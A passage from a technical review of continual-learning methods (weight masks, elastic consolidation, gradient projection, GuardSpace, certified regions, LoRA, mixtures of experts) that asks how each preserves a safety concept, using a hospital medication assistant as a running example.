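Choosing which weights to protect is also difficult. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that two tasks rely on mostly different weights when separate copies of a model learn them, but on heavily overlapping weights when one model learns them in turn. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) found that the important weights change during fine-tuning, so a mask fixed at the start becomes outdated. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites earlier studies in which locating and freezing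 the parameters behind a model's safe behaviour did not reliably keep the model safe.

### Limits on the direction of change

Elastic weight consolidation is the soft version of parameter isolation. It penalizes each weight for moving away from its old value instead of freezing selected weights with a mask. Kirkpatrick and colleagues set the strength of each weight's penalty, Fᵢ, from the Fisher information, which for a single weight is the average squared gradient on the old task. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and the new task's loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Adding the penalty ½Fθ² moves the minimum to θ = 1/(1 + F), so a weight with F = 9 moves to 0.1 and one with F = 0.1 moves to about 0.91. Even an important weight moves a little if that lowers the new task's loss.

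The method let one network learn several Atari games in a row, whereas with plain training it never learned more than one. It still scored lower than separate networks trained for each of the ten games. To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on one game and added noise to its weights only in directions they estimated had no effect on its output. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell as much as it did under noise that merely avoided the important weights. The estimate had therefore classed some weights as unimportant when they mattered. If a goal concept depended on one of those weights, the method would protect that weight too weakly.

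Another approach leaves the weights free but removes harmful directions from each update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used it to stop safety training from damaging a model's general abilities. They take a few hundred examples of an ability, such as answering truthfully, and compute the gradient of the loss on them, which is the direction that would harm that ability fastest. They then subtract from each safety update whatever part lies along it:

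g′ = g − (g · u)u

Here *g* is the gradient of the safety loss and *u* is the ability's gradient scaled to length 1. When there are several abilities, the method subtracts a part of *g* for each independent direction.

The guarantee is only first-order, meaning it treats the loss as linear. Suppose two weights *x* and *y* are both 0, and an ability's loss is *x* + *y*², so its gradient is (1, 0). If the safety gradient is (3, 4), the projection leaves (0, 4). A step of size 0.1 then moves *y* to −0.4 and raises the ability's loss by 0.16, although the first-order estimate is no change. Such errors can build up over many steps. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) found that a first-order model can be accurate and still fail to predict a full training run, and recommends computing bounds on forgetting separately for each starting state and each fact.

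Sun and colleagues therefore recompute the directions regularly. On Qwen2.5-7B, two stages of ordinary safety training cut the score on a test of short factual questions from 3.3% to 0.5%, and an instruction-following score from 64% to 52%. With projection, the scores were 3.0% and 64%, and refusal of harmful requests stayed about the same. General knowledge was slightly worse with projection than without it. In a one-stage test, directions computed only once gave no protection on the factual questions. Protecting only helpfulness also did little for factual accuracy, so developers have to know which abilities they want to keep.

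The hospital has the opposite need, to protect a safety rule during later training on something else. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed GuardSpace for this in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*. They run harmful prompts through a model and record the inputs to each layer. Then they freeze the weights most relevant to these prompts and train a low-rank correction, passing its input through a projection P that removes every direction the recorded inputs use. If a layer's old weights are *W* and the trained correction is *D*, the layer now computes *Wx* + *D*P*x*. For a recorded input, P*x* = 0, so the layer gives its old output. The next layer then receives its old input, so its output is also unchanged, and so on through the network.

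This method preserves activations on a chosen list of inputs. Suppose the recorded inputs all lie along the first of two axes, so that P keeps only the second entry, and the correction has weights 5 and 7. The correction adds nothing on the recorded input (2, 0), but it adds 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 on a new harmful prompt with input (2, 0.5). The protection therefore depends on how well the recorded inputs cover the ways harm can come up.

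In practice it covered them fairly well. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematical word problems and measured how often it gave harmful responses. With GuardSpace, the rate was 3.6% and accuracy on the word problems was 28%, compared with 14.4% and 26% for the best earlier method. Other researchers use the same idea to protect general abilities during safety training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, builds its projection from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code.

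### Certified regions

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) notes that US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow planned updates to medical models only if developers can demonstrate in advance that the updates are safe. The paper's method gives each weight a permitted range, such that any network with all its weights in range provably meets some requirement on the old task. Developers can then use any training method and any data, as long as they move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

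To check the ranges, the method calculates the lowest and highest activations they allow. Suppose a harm unit receives an input of 3 and its weight may lie anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1. Its activation is between 5.7 and 6.3. If the next weight may lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the final score is between 5.13 and 6.93. An assistant that holds orders scoring above 5 will therefore hold this one however training changes the weights within those ranges. One more layer with the same range as the last lowers the lower bound to about 4.6, and the proof fails. In deep networks the calculated bounds also become wider than the true ones, which leaves the early layers almost no room to change.

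The formal guarantee covers average accuracy on inputs of the old kind. Because developers can only test a sample, they need a margin for chance. With 1,000 fresh ward orders and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points, so certifying 90% accuracy requires a worst-case accuracy of 93.9% on the sample. The guarantee doesn't cover patients at home, and an average can hide a dangerous change. If orders for newborns make up 1% of ward orders, the assistant could start getting all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

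Certified ranges can also leave too little room for learning. In one test on handwritten digits, a small network reached only 20% accuracy on its second task when the ranges were computed from the first task alone. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used some data from the second task to decide which weights needed room, accuracy rose to 73%. To do the same, the hospital would need home-monitoring data before it fixed the ranges. In the experiments with language models, the researchers certified only a single linear layer on top of frozen embeddings, which is closer to a readout than to the representations inside a model.

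### Scores on the four tests

None of these methods guarantees reference preservation, so the last column of the table shows how much later training can correct a concept that was wrong from the start.

| Method | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Correcting an old concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | Exact | Exact on every input | Exact if the old column answers | Only in a new column |
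| PackNet | Exact after the first pruning | Exact under the old mask | Exact under the old mask | Only under a new mask |
| Hard attention masks | Nearly exact | Nearly exact under the old mask | Nearly exact under the old mask | Mostly under a new mask |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Important ones move less | No guarantee | No guarantee | Possible, against the springs |
| Gradient projection (Sun and colleagues) | Free to change | No guarantee | Loss on reference examples, to first order | Possible |
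| GuardSpace | Partly frozen | Exact on the sampled prompts | Exact on the sampled prompts | Not on the sampled prompts |
| Certified regions | Stay within ranges | No guarantee | Average accuracy on old kinds of input, with stated confidence | Possible within the ranges |

The mother and newborn who share a record number show why the last column matters. A progressive network would keep treating them as one patient for as long as the old column handles ward orders. GuardSpace would do the same if its sample included their order. Elastic weight consolidation would make the mistake harder to correct if the old task relied heavily on the weights behind it.

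Certified regions allow more changes here because the requirement is based on the pharmacist's labels rather than the assistant's earlier answers. If the pharmacist marked the newborn's dose as dangerous, correcting the mistake raises the measured accuracy, and the certificate permits the correction as long as the necessary weights can change enough within their ranges. The hospital could extend this to patients at home by having the pharmacist label some of their orders too, but it would have to collect those orders before computing the ranges.

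## Adapters and low-rank updates compared with full fine-tuning

Developers who want to teach a language model something new without changing its weights usually train adapters, which are small new parts inserted into the frozen model. Unlike the new parts of a progressive network, adapters affect the old parts, because they change the inputs to the old layers. The old layers' activations therefore generally change, even though their weights stay the same.

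### Additions that start at zero

A bottleneck adapter is a small network inside a layer of the transformer. It compresses the activations *h* into a much shorter list, applies a simple nonlinear function *f*, expands the result to the original length and adds it to *h*:

h′ = h + U f(D h)

The matrix *D* compresses and *U* expands. If a model uses 4,096 numbers per token and the adapter compresses them to 64, the two matrices together have about 524,000 weights. One full matrix in the same model has almost 17 million. Developers can set *U* to zero before training, so that h′ = h when training begins.

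The leading method of this kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an AI company's report on its own experiments. LoRA adds a correction to an existing weight matrix *W*. Where the old layer computed *Wx*, the new one computes

(W + (α/r) BA) x

Here *A* compresses the input to *r* numbers, where *r* is called the rank, *B* expands them again, and α is a constant that scales the correction. With a rank of 16 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, *A* and *B* together have about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the number in the matrix they correct. *A* starts with random values and *B* starts at zero, so the correction starts at zero. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other.

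A third method inserts whole new layers. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a new layer whose final matrices are zero, called an identity block, leaves the stream unchanged. The new layers in LLaMA Pro, the expanded language model mentioned earlier, started as identity blocks.

Before training, all three methods pass the tests for weights, activations and outputs on every possible input, but the model hasn't learned anything yet. Once training moves *U*, *B* or the new layer's final matrices away from zero, every old layer after that point can receive a different input. Only the layers below the first adapter are sure to keep their old activations. If the hospital puts adapters in layers 20 and above, a harm probe on layer 10 will give any text the same score as before, but a probe on layer 25 may give a different one.

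### A correction in two dimensions

Suppose a frozen layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weights are the identity matrix, which passes everything through unchanged. A dangerous order arrives as the input (1, 0), so the layer's activation is also (1, 0). The harm readout has weights (1, 0) and gives a score of 1. The assistant holds any order that scores above 0.5, so it holds this one.

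The developers now train a rank-one correction on home-monitoring records. Suppose *A* ends up with weights (1, 0) and *B* with weights (−0.6, 0.8), and α/r is 1. For the dangerous order, *A* gives 1 and *B* turns this into (−0.6, 0.8). The activation becomes (1, 0) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.8), and the score falls to 0.4. The order goes through, although training changed neither the layer's old weights nor the readout.

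The same correction adds nothing to the output for the input (0, 1), because *A* maps that input to 0. If the hospital had tested the new version only on orders like that one, it would have found no difference.

Removing the correction restores the score of 1. Developers often merge the correction into the weights instead, storing only the sum of the two matrices. The merged layer has the rows (0.4, 0) and (0.8, 1). It behaves just as the layer and its correction did together, and it runs as fast as the original because it needs no extra calculation. But nobody can work out the old weights from the merged matrix alone, so the hospital would need a saved copy of the correction or of the original model to get the score of 1 back.

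An unmerged adapter gives a guarantee much like PackNet's, since switching it off restores the old network exactly. Thinking Machines notes that one server can keep many adapters in memory alongside one set of unchanged weights and use them all at once. The hospital could therefore process ward orders without an adapter and home-monitoring orders with one. As with a progressive network, it would still need a way to tell the two kinds of order apart.

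LoRA also doesn't change any matrix that developers don't attach it to. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. LoRA left the embedding and output layers bit-for-bit identical to the original, while full fine-tuning changed both. This could matter for the forgetting that *A Deafening Silence* found in the output embeddings of rare words. But a frozen output layer can still give different answers if its input activations change.

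### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known early comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained the language model Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. For each subject they tried both raw text (up to 20 billion tokens) and a smaller set of questions with answers. They measured learning by the share of new programming or mathematics problems the model solved, and forgetting by its average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

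After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the programming problems and the best LoRA model solved 22.4%. The LoRA model kept more of its earlier abilities, scoring 61.7% on three tests of them, compared with 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. When the training data was programming questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50% and still forgot less. LoRA at the commonly used rank of 16 reached only 36% after four passes through the data.

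When trained on raw mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but forgot almost as much. It scored 20.3% on word problems, against 29.3% for full fine-tuning, and 61.6% on the older tests, against 61.3%. Biderman and colleagues point out that a model which changes less will trivially forget less, so methods should be compared by how much they forget for a given amount of learning. By that standard, LoRA looked better for code and full fine-tuning looked better for mathematics.

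Even this result depends on the learning rate, which sets how much training changes the weights at each step. Biderman and colleagues used the rate at which each method learned best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead compared the methods across a range of rates. With the small model GPT-2, for every LoRA model there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics. Keeping only each method's best rate for learning reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result. Developers can also make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less by lowering the learning rate.

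This result depends on fine-tuning with the same optimizer as the original training. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Models trained with AdamW, a common optimizer, forgot less when fine-tuning also used AdamW, and models trained with Muon, a newer one, did better with Muon. A hospital that buys a model may not know which optimizer its makers used.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on a set of medical exam questions. Each method taught the model Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer about 27% of the questions it had previously got wrong. Of the questions it had previously got right, the model got 46.5% wrong after full fine-tuning and 50.4% wrong after LoRA. These losses may be unusually large because the experiment used SGD, a plain optimizer that Liu and colleagues found to cause much more forgetting than AdamW. Still,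 LoRA freezes the old weights, and this evidently did not reduce the forgetting.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning also leave different marks on the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found these marks with the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input extends along a singular vector *v*, multiplies this by a singular value σ, and outputs the result along another singular vector *u*. The parts with the largest singular values have the most influence on what the layer does.

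An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that doesn't resemble any singular vector of the original. To find intruder dimensions, Shuttleworth and colleagues compute the matrix's singular vectors before and after fine-tuning. They take the ten new vectors with the largest singular values and compare each one with every old vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If the highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, the new vector counts as an intruder.

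A new direction can be unlike each of the old ones even when the old ones span the whole space. In two dimensions, no direction is far from both axes, but in 100 dimensions, a vector with 0.1 in every entry has a length of 1 and a similarity of only 0.1 to each axis. If the old matrix stretches its input between one and two times along the axes, and a correction of strength 10 acts along this new direction, the updated matrix will stretch its input most along roughly the new direction.

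Models fine-tuned with LoRA contained many intruders, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but not at 2,048, where LoRA begins to resemble full fine-tuning. Models with more intruders also forgot more. Across runs of RoBERTa, a smaller model, at different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97. At high learning rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

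To test whether the intruders cause the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the largest one in each matrix and left everything else alone. They set

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) σuvᵀ

where W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, and the last term acts on the intruder. With λ = 1 nothing changes, and with λ = 0 the intruder disappears. In a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and cost 0.1% in accuracy on the new task. Strengthening the intruders made forgetting worse. When the researchers weakened an old singular vector of similar size instead, forgetting also went up, so the benefit doesn't come from shrinking the weights in general.

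LoRA's advantage can reverse when a model learns several tasks in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging the LoRA correction into the weights after each task and starting a new one. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the first task, but its performance on earlier tasks fell much faster as training continued, and fell fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. The researchers retrained the output head for every task before testing it, so a mismatched head can't explain the drop. They conclude that developers should keep adapters separate.

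Other experiments don't all agree. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning over a sequence of tasks. Full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned more to begin with. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. In its mathematical model of a small network, LoRA protects the first task only if the network's units haven't yet specialised in it. After they specialise, LoRA reuses them for the second task and forgets as much as full fine-tuning. If that carries over to large models, LoRA would do little to protect a well-developed concept of harm.

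Methods that preserve a model's behavior on a list of recorded inputs, such as GuardSpace, also become less effective over a sequence of updates. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) observes that such a constraint holds a layer steady for fixed inputs, but the layer's inputs drift as training continues. GuardSpace avoids this within one round of training, but a later adapter without its protection could bring the drift back.

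Developers may be able to predict when intruders will appear. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong a correction each layer can take before a new direction joins its most influential ones. In simplified form, the threshold is

s* = θ / c

where θ depends only on the layer's original weights and *c* is the strength of the correction in its strongest direction. If θ is 6 and *c* is 4, then s* is 1.5, and the correction would have to become one and a half times as strong to produce an intruder. If θ is only 3, s* is 0.75 and the layer should already have one.

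Across 18 adapters, this prediction fell within a factor of two of the true threshold for 82% of layers. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its layers does about as well, but that requires measuring the thresholds first and doesn't distinguish the layers at risk. Given one layer with intruders and one without, the formula identified the one with intruders 89% of the time.

The thresholds differ greatly between models. With LoRA at rank 256, 91% of Mistral's layers had intruders, while none of OLMo-2's did. Full fine-tuning stays below every layer's threshold because it spreads its changes over many directions. When Xie and Alanwar made changes of equal size to different layers, the layers above their thresholds caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as the ones below. Limiting the correction layer by layer cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, with no loss on the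 new task. The total size of an update is therefore a poor predictor of the damage it does, and a hospital that checked only how far its model's weights had moved could miss a concentrated change to the layer that represents harm.

LoRA causes relatively little forgetting for an adapter method. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared it with five alternatives, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

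### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

A method that protects old concepts helps little if it learns so badly that developers abandon it. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets typical of post-training, if developers tuned it properly. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA also had to cover the large matrices that process each token separately, not only the attention matrices. Attention-only LoRA did worse even with the same number of trained weights. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

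If the dataset holds more information than the adapter can store, learning slows down. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to reach that limit. Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt at a problem gives the model about one bit of information, whether the answer was right. 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems would therefore give about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, and in the experiments it learned as well as full fine-tuning.

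In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on data from four real business tasks. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

The gap may be wider on some safety tasks, though much of the difference in one study probably came from the choice of learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to recognise unsafe prompts. In its main test, which used learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning reached 84.6% accuracy and LoRA 82.6%. At a lower rate, LoRA gained 3.4 points on the validation data and full fine-tuning only 0.2.

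### Learning from a teacher or from its own attempts

Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change, but how much a model forgets also depends on what it trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers somebody else wrote. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each answer gets a reward based on how good it is, and training makes the good ones more likely.

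Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. With reinforcement learning, the models improved on the new task and kept nearly all their old abilities. With supervised training they reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more. The researchers found that forgetting followed the distance between the old and new models' answers on the new task. They measured this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

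KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

where *p*(*y*) is the old model's probability of giving answer *y*, *q*(*y*) is the new model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

Suppose the hospital assistant responds to a certain order with "hold this order" with probability 0.6, "refer to the pharmacist" with probability 0.2, and "approve" with probability 0.2, and either of the first two is correct. Reinforcement learning makes the wrong answer rare and scales up the others in proportion, giving probabilities of about 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.43. If supervised training instead uses examples from a teacher who always refers such orders to the pharmacist, the probabilities become 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The assistant is again right 99% of the time, but the divergence is 2.74 because it has also unlearned a correct answer it used to give.

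Shenfeld and colleagues checked this explanation on a small image network that had learned to recognise clothes and digits. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights accounted for 34–58%, depending on the measure, and the change in activations accounted for 52–55%. When the researchers chose the supervised examples to minimise the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In language models, the divergence accounted for less of the variation in forgetting, 71%.

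These figures are relevant to the first three of the four tests. How close weights and activations stay to their old values predicts rather poorly whether a network will keep its old skills, although keeping them exactly the same guarantees that it will. This result applies to skills, but a stored probe depends directly on the activations, so it can fail after fine-tuning with LoRA or any other method that changes them.

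*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on larger models. Its measure of forgetting included two safety tests, which checked whether the model still refused harmful requests and resisted attempts to trick it. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
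|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. Chen and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own recent answers. Supervised training on answers the model had written before training began still caused a lot of forgetting, but most of it went away when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The link with KL divergence didn't always hold in their experiments.

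A more recent paper, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), disputes that training on the model's own answers is what matters. It repeated the general-knowledge experiment in the table with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Supervised training then matched reinforcement learning on the new task, with essentially no loss elsewhere. In another experiment, on tool use, gentler settings lowered the new-task score by about 1 point but reduced the loss of older ability by more than 9 points. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that the model learned too little. Joshi and colleagues explain that smaller batches help with this because the model takes more small steps in the same number of passes through the data.

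On this evidence, the large losses in the table come mostly from training too aggressively. Training on the model's own answers seems less sensitive to the choice of settings, since it worked across a wider range of them. But Joshi and colleagues found that it too could cause heavy forgetting when they chose the settings only for performance on the new task. Marek and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting up to a point, but the model then needs proportionally more steps to learn the same amount.

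The source of the examples can matter even if they are all correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that a network that learns a teacher's style along with the right answers can shift its boundary between right and wrong on older tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on a third model's answers. The model from the teacher's family forgot much less than the one from a different family. For the hospital, this means a pharmacist's correct answers could still disturb the assistant's existing knowledge if they are very unlike its own answers.

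Developers can get some of the benefit without reinforcement learning by changing what they replay. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed the model's own earlier answers into later training. In its hardest test, ordinary sequential training lowered scores on earlier tasks by 13.9 points on average. The drop was 0.7 points when the replayed answers amounted to a tenth of the usual quantity of old data, and 2.3 points when they amounted to a hundredth.

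There is less evidence on what happens inside the model. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model relied on 297 of these heads to answer chemistry questions before further training. It still used about 52% of them after supervised training, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, not the original, so it may have restored some heads that supervised training had displaced. The study covers only one model and one subject.

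The assistant's concept of a patient would probably change less if it learned from its own attempts than if it imitated a teacher at aggressive settings, but some mistakes in that concept would be harder to correct. If the assistant almost never treats a mother and her newborn as two patients, it will rarely produce a correct answer for the reward to reinforce. The pharmacist would then have to write the correct answers, and training on them would have to move the assistant further from its old behaviour.

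## Mixtures of experts and the router that chooses among them

A separate adapter preserves a model's old behaviour only if something decides which inputs should use it. A mixture of experts learns to make this decision. It has several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process each token and how much weight each one's output gets. Many large language models already use this design because it saves computation. For example, Mixtral 8×7B has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token (Mu and Lin, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*).

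The design also seems to suit additive learning, since developers can add experts for new material and freeze the old ones. But the router divides a fixed total weight among the experts, so any weight it gives a new expert comes from the old ones.

### How the router shares out weight

In a transformer, the experts usually replace the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately. The router gives each expert a score, typically by multiplying the token's activations by a list of weights for that expert and adding up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

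gⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

Here sⱼ is the score of expert *j*, and the sum runs over all the experts. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results:

y = Σⱼ gⱼ Eⱼ(x)

Suppose the hospital assistant has two experts, and the router gives them scores of 2 and 1 for a dangerous order. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first expert's output for harm is 7 and the second's is 1, the layer's output is 0.73 × 7 + 0.27 × 1 = 5.4. The assistant holds any order with a harm output above 5, so it holds this one.

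The developers freeze both experts and add a third for home monitoring, which gets a score of 2 for the same order. The weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The old experts' outputs don't change, and their weights stay in the ratio of 2.7 to 1. But if the third expert's output for harm is 0, the layer's output falls to 0.42 × 7 + 0.16 × 1 = 3.1, and the order goes through.

In general, if a new expert gets weight *p*, the layer's new output is

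y′ = (1 − p) y + p Eₙ(x)

where *y* is the old output and Eₙ is the new expert. The output stays the same only if *p* is zero or the new expert's output equals the old experts' combined output. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

Most large models use top-*k* selection, which runs only the *k* highest-scoring experts. With *k* = 2, the second expert doesn't run because its score of 1 is lower than the third expert's score of 2. The other two experts get weights of 0.5 each, and the output is 3.5. If the hospital had placed a harm probe inside the second expert, the probe would have no activations to read for this order.

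Top-*k* selection can also leave the old output unchanged. If the third expert's score were 0.9, the router would not select that expert. At 1.1, the third expert would replace the second, and the output would fall to just under 5. A small change in one score can therefore reverse the assistant's decision. A progressive network avoids this problem because its connections run one way and its outputs are separate.

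### Adding experts to a trained model

In *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts* (2023), Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model on English web pages and Wikipedia, then on text in other languages, then on conversations. For each new collection, they added a limited number of experts and extended the router to score them. The new experts started as copies of old ones because experts that started with random weights did poorly. They froze the old experts and the part of the router that scores them.

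They kept training the attention layers and the other layers that all text passes through, reasoning that these have to fit every collection. As with adapters, the frozen parts can therefore receive different inputs after training. To limit the damage, the researchers penalised the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new text. In the hospital, this penalty would compare the two models' answers on home-monitoring records but not on ward notes. The method did better than earlier lifelong-learning methods on 19 language tasks.

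Many later systems freeze the whole original model and use small adapters or LoRA corrections as the experts. This keeps the shared layers from changing, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to divide weight among the experts. In *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined an image classifier that adds experts as it learns new classes. Although the old experts stayed frozen, the router gave weight to later experts on images from the first task, which those experts had never been trained on.

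### Router drift and expert drift

A router can also change without any new experts, simply because training continues. *Router Drift Control* (2026), which studies this in reinforcement learning, gives the derivative of each selected expert's weight:

∂gₑ/∂sⱼ = gₑ (1[e = j] − gⱼ)

The bracket 1[e = j] is 1 when *e* and *j* are the same expert and 0 otherwise. Raising one expert's score therefore lowers the weight of every other selected expert. In the two-expert example, raising the second expert's score by 0.1 lowers the first expert's weight by about 0.02.

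In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm changes to the router do by themselves. They trained a vision-language model on eight tasks in turn, the first being science questions, and saved the router and experts after each task. They then tested the model on the science questions, using the experts and representations from the first task but routers from later ones. Accuracy fell by 0.8% with the router from the second task, 2.1% with the one from the seventh, and 1.3% with the one from the last.

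In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues froze the experts from each later stage and retrained only the router on the science questions. Accuracy still didn't return to its original level, so the experts had lost some of their ability too. They call this expert drift. Without protection, the model lost about 12 points on the science questions by the end of the sequence, far more than the later routers alone caused.

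Some of the forgetting was superficial. After the second task, 70.6% of the model's correct answers to the science questions were marked wrong only because it now wrote "a" instead of "A". A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't always mean that a model has lost a concept.

Router drift may still do more harm than the swapping experiment suggests. When Xie and colleagues constrained only the router, average accuracy over the eight tasks rose from 50.6% to 61.3%. The router also determines which experts each new task trains, so a steadier router probably protects the old experts from being overwritten.

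*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) offers further evidence that changing a router can change what a model does while its experts stay the same. It updated only the routers of two language models, and both then solved somewhat more competition mathematics problems for most of the attempt limits tested. The frozen experts already had some ability that the old routing left unused. Presumably a change in routing could also stop a model from using an ability its experts still have.

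Further training doesn't always make these models forget much. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) continued training OLMoE on 35 billion tokens of text in many languages. The model improved substantially in the other languages and got only slightly worse in English. Most of the new text wasn't in English, but any English text in it would have worked like replay.

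### Attention as a source of forgetting

Attention heads pick up different kinds of information, and a transformer combines their outputs before the router computes its scores. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, argue that combining the outputs before routing is the main cause of forgetting in mixtures of experts. Their explanation doesn't require new training to overwrite the attention weights.

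Probes trained on the router's input in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, could detect a text's subject area, its stance, how common a token was, and the token's position, all from the same list of activations. Tokens with different combinations of these features pulled the model's weights in almost unrelated directions during training. But the router often sent many combinations to the same expert, so training on one combination could disturb the others.

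To measure this, the researchers calculated an effective number of combinations for each expert:

N = 1 / Σ p(c)²

where *p*(*c*) is the share of the expert's old tokens that have combination *c*. An expert that handles four equally common combinations has N = 4. If one combination makes up 90% of its tokens and another 10%, N is only about 1.2. Experts with a higher N showed larger increases in loss on old tasks.

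At the hospital, one expert might handle nurses' clipped notes about newborns' doses. If home-monitoring records are also clipped, the router could send them to the same expert, and training on them could damage what that expert had learned about newborns.

The researchers then divided the router's input into slices, one for each head, and gave each slice its own router and experts. As the model learned eight tasks in turn, its scores on earlier tasks fell by 4.5 points on average. An ordinary mixture with the same number of parameters and almost the same number of possible routes lost 9.3 points, so extra capacity can't explain the difference. But on the larger Qwen3-8B, the sliced version lost 5.1 points and an ordinary mixture lost 5.5, so mixed inputs may matter much less in large models.

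If developers keep training the attention layers, a frozen router can also start choosing different experts, because its input changes. Suppose the router calculates one expert's score as twice the first entry of its input. If training lowers that entry from 1 to 0.4, the score falls from 2 to 0.8, and another expert with a score of 1 now ranks above it.

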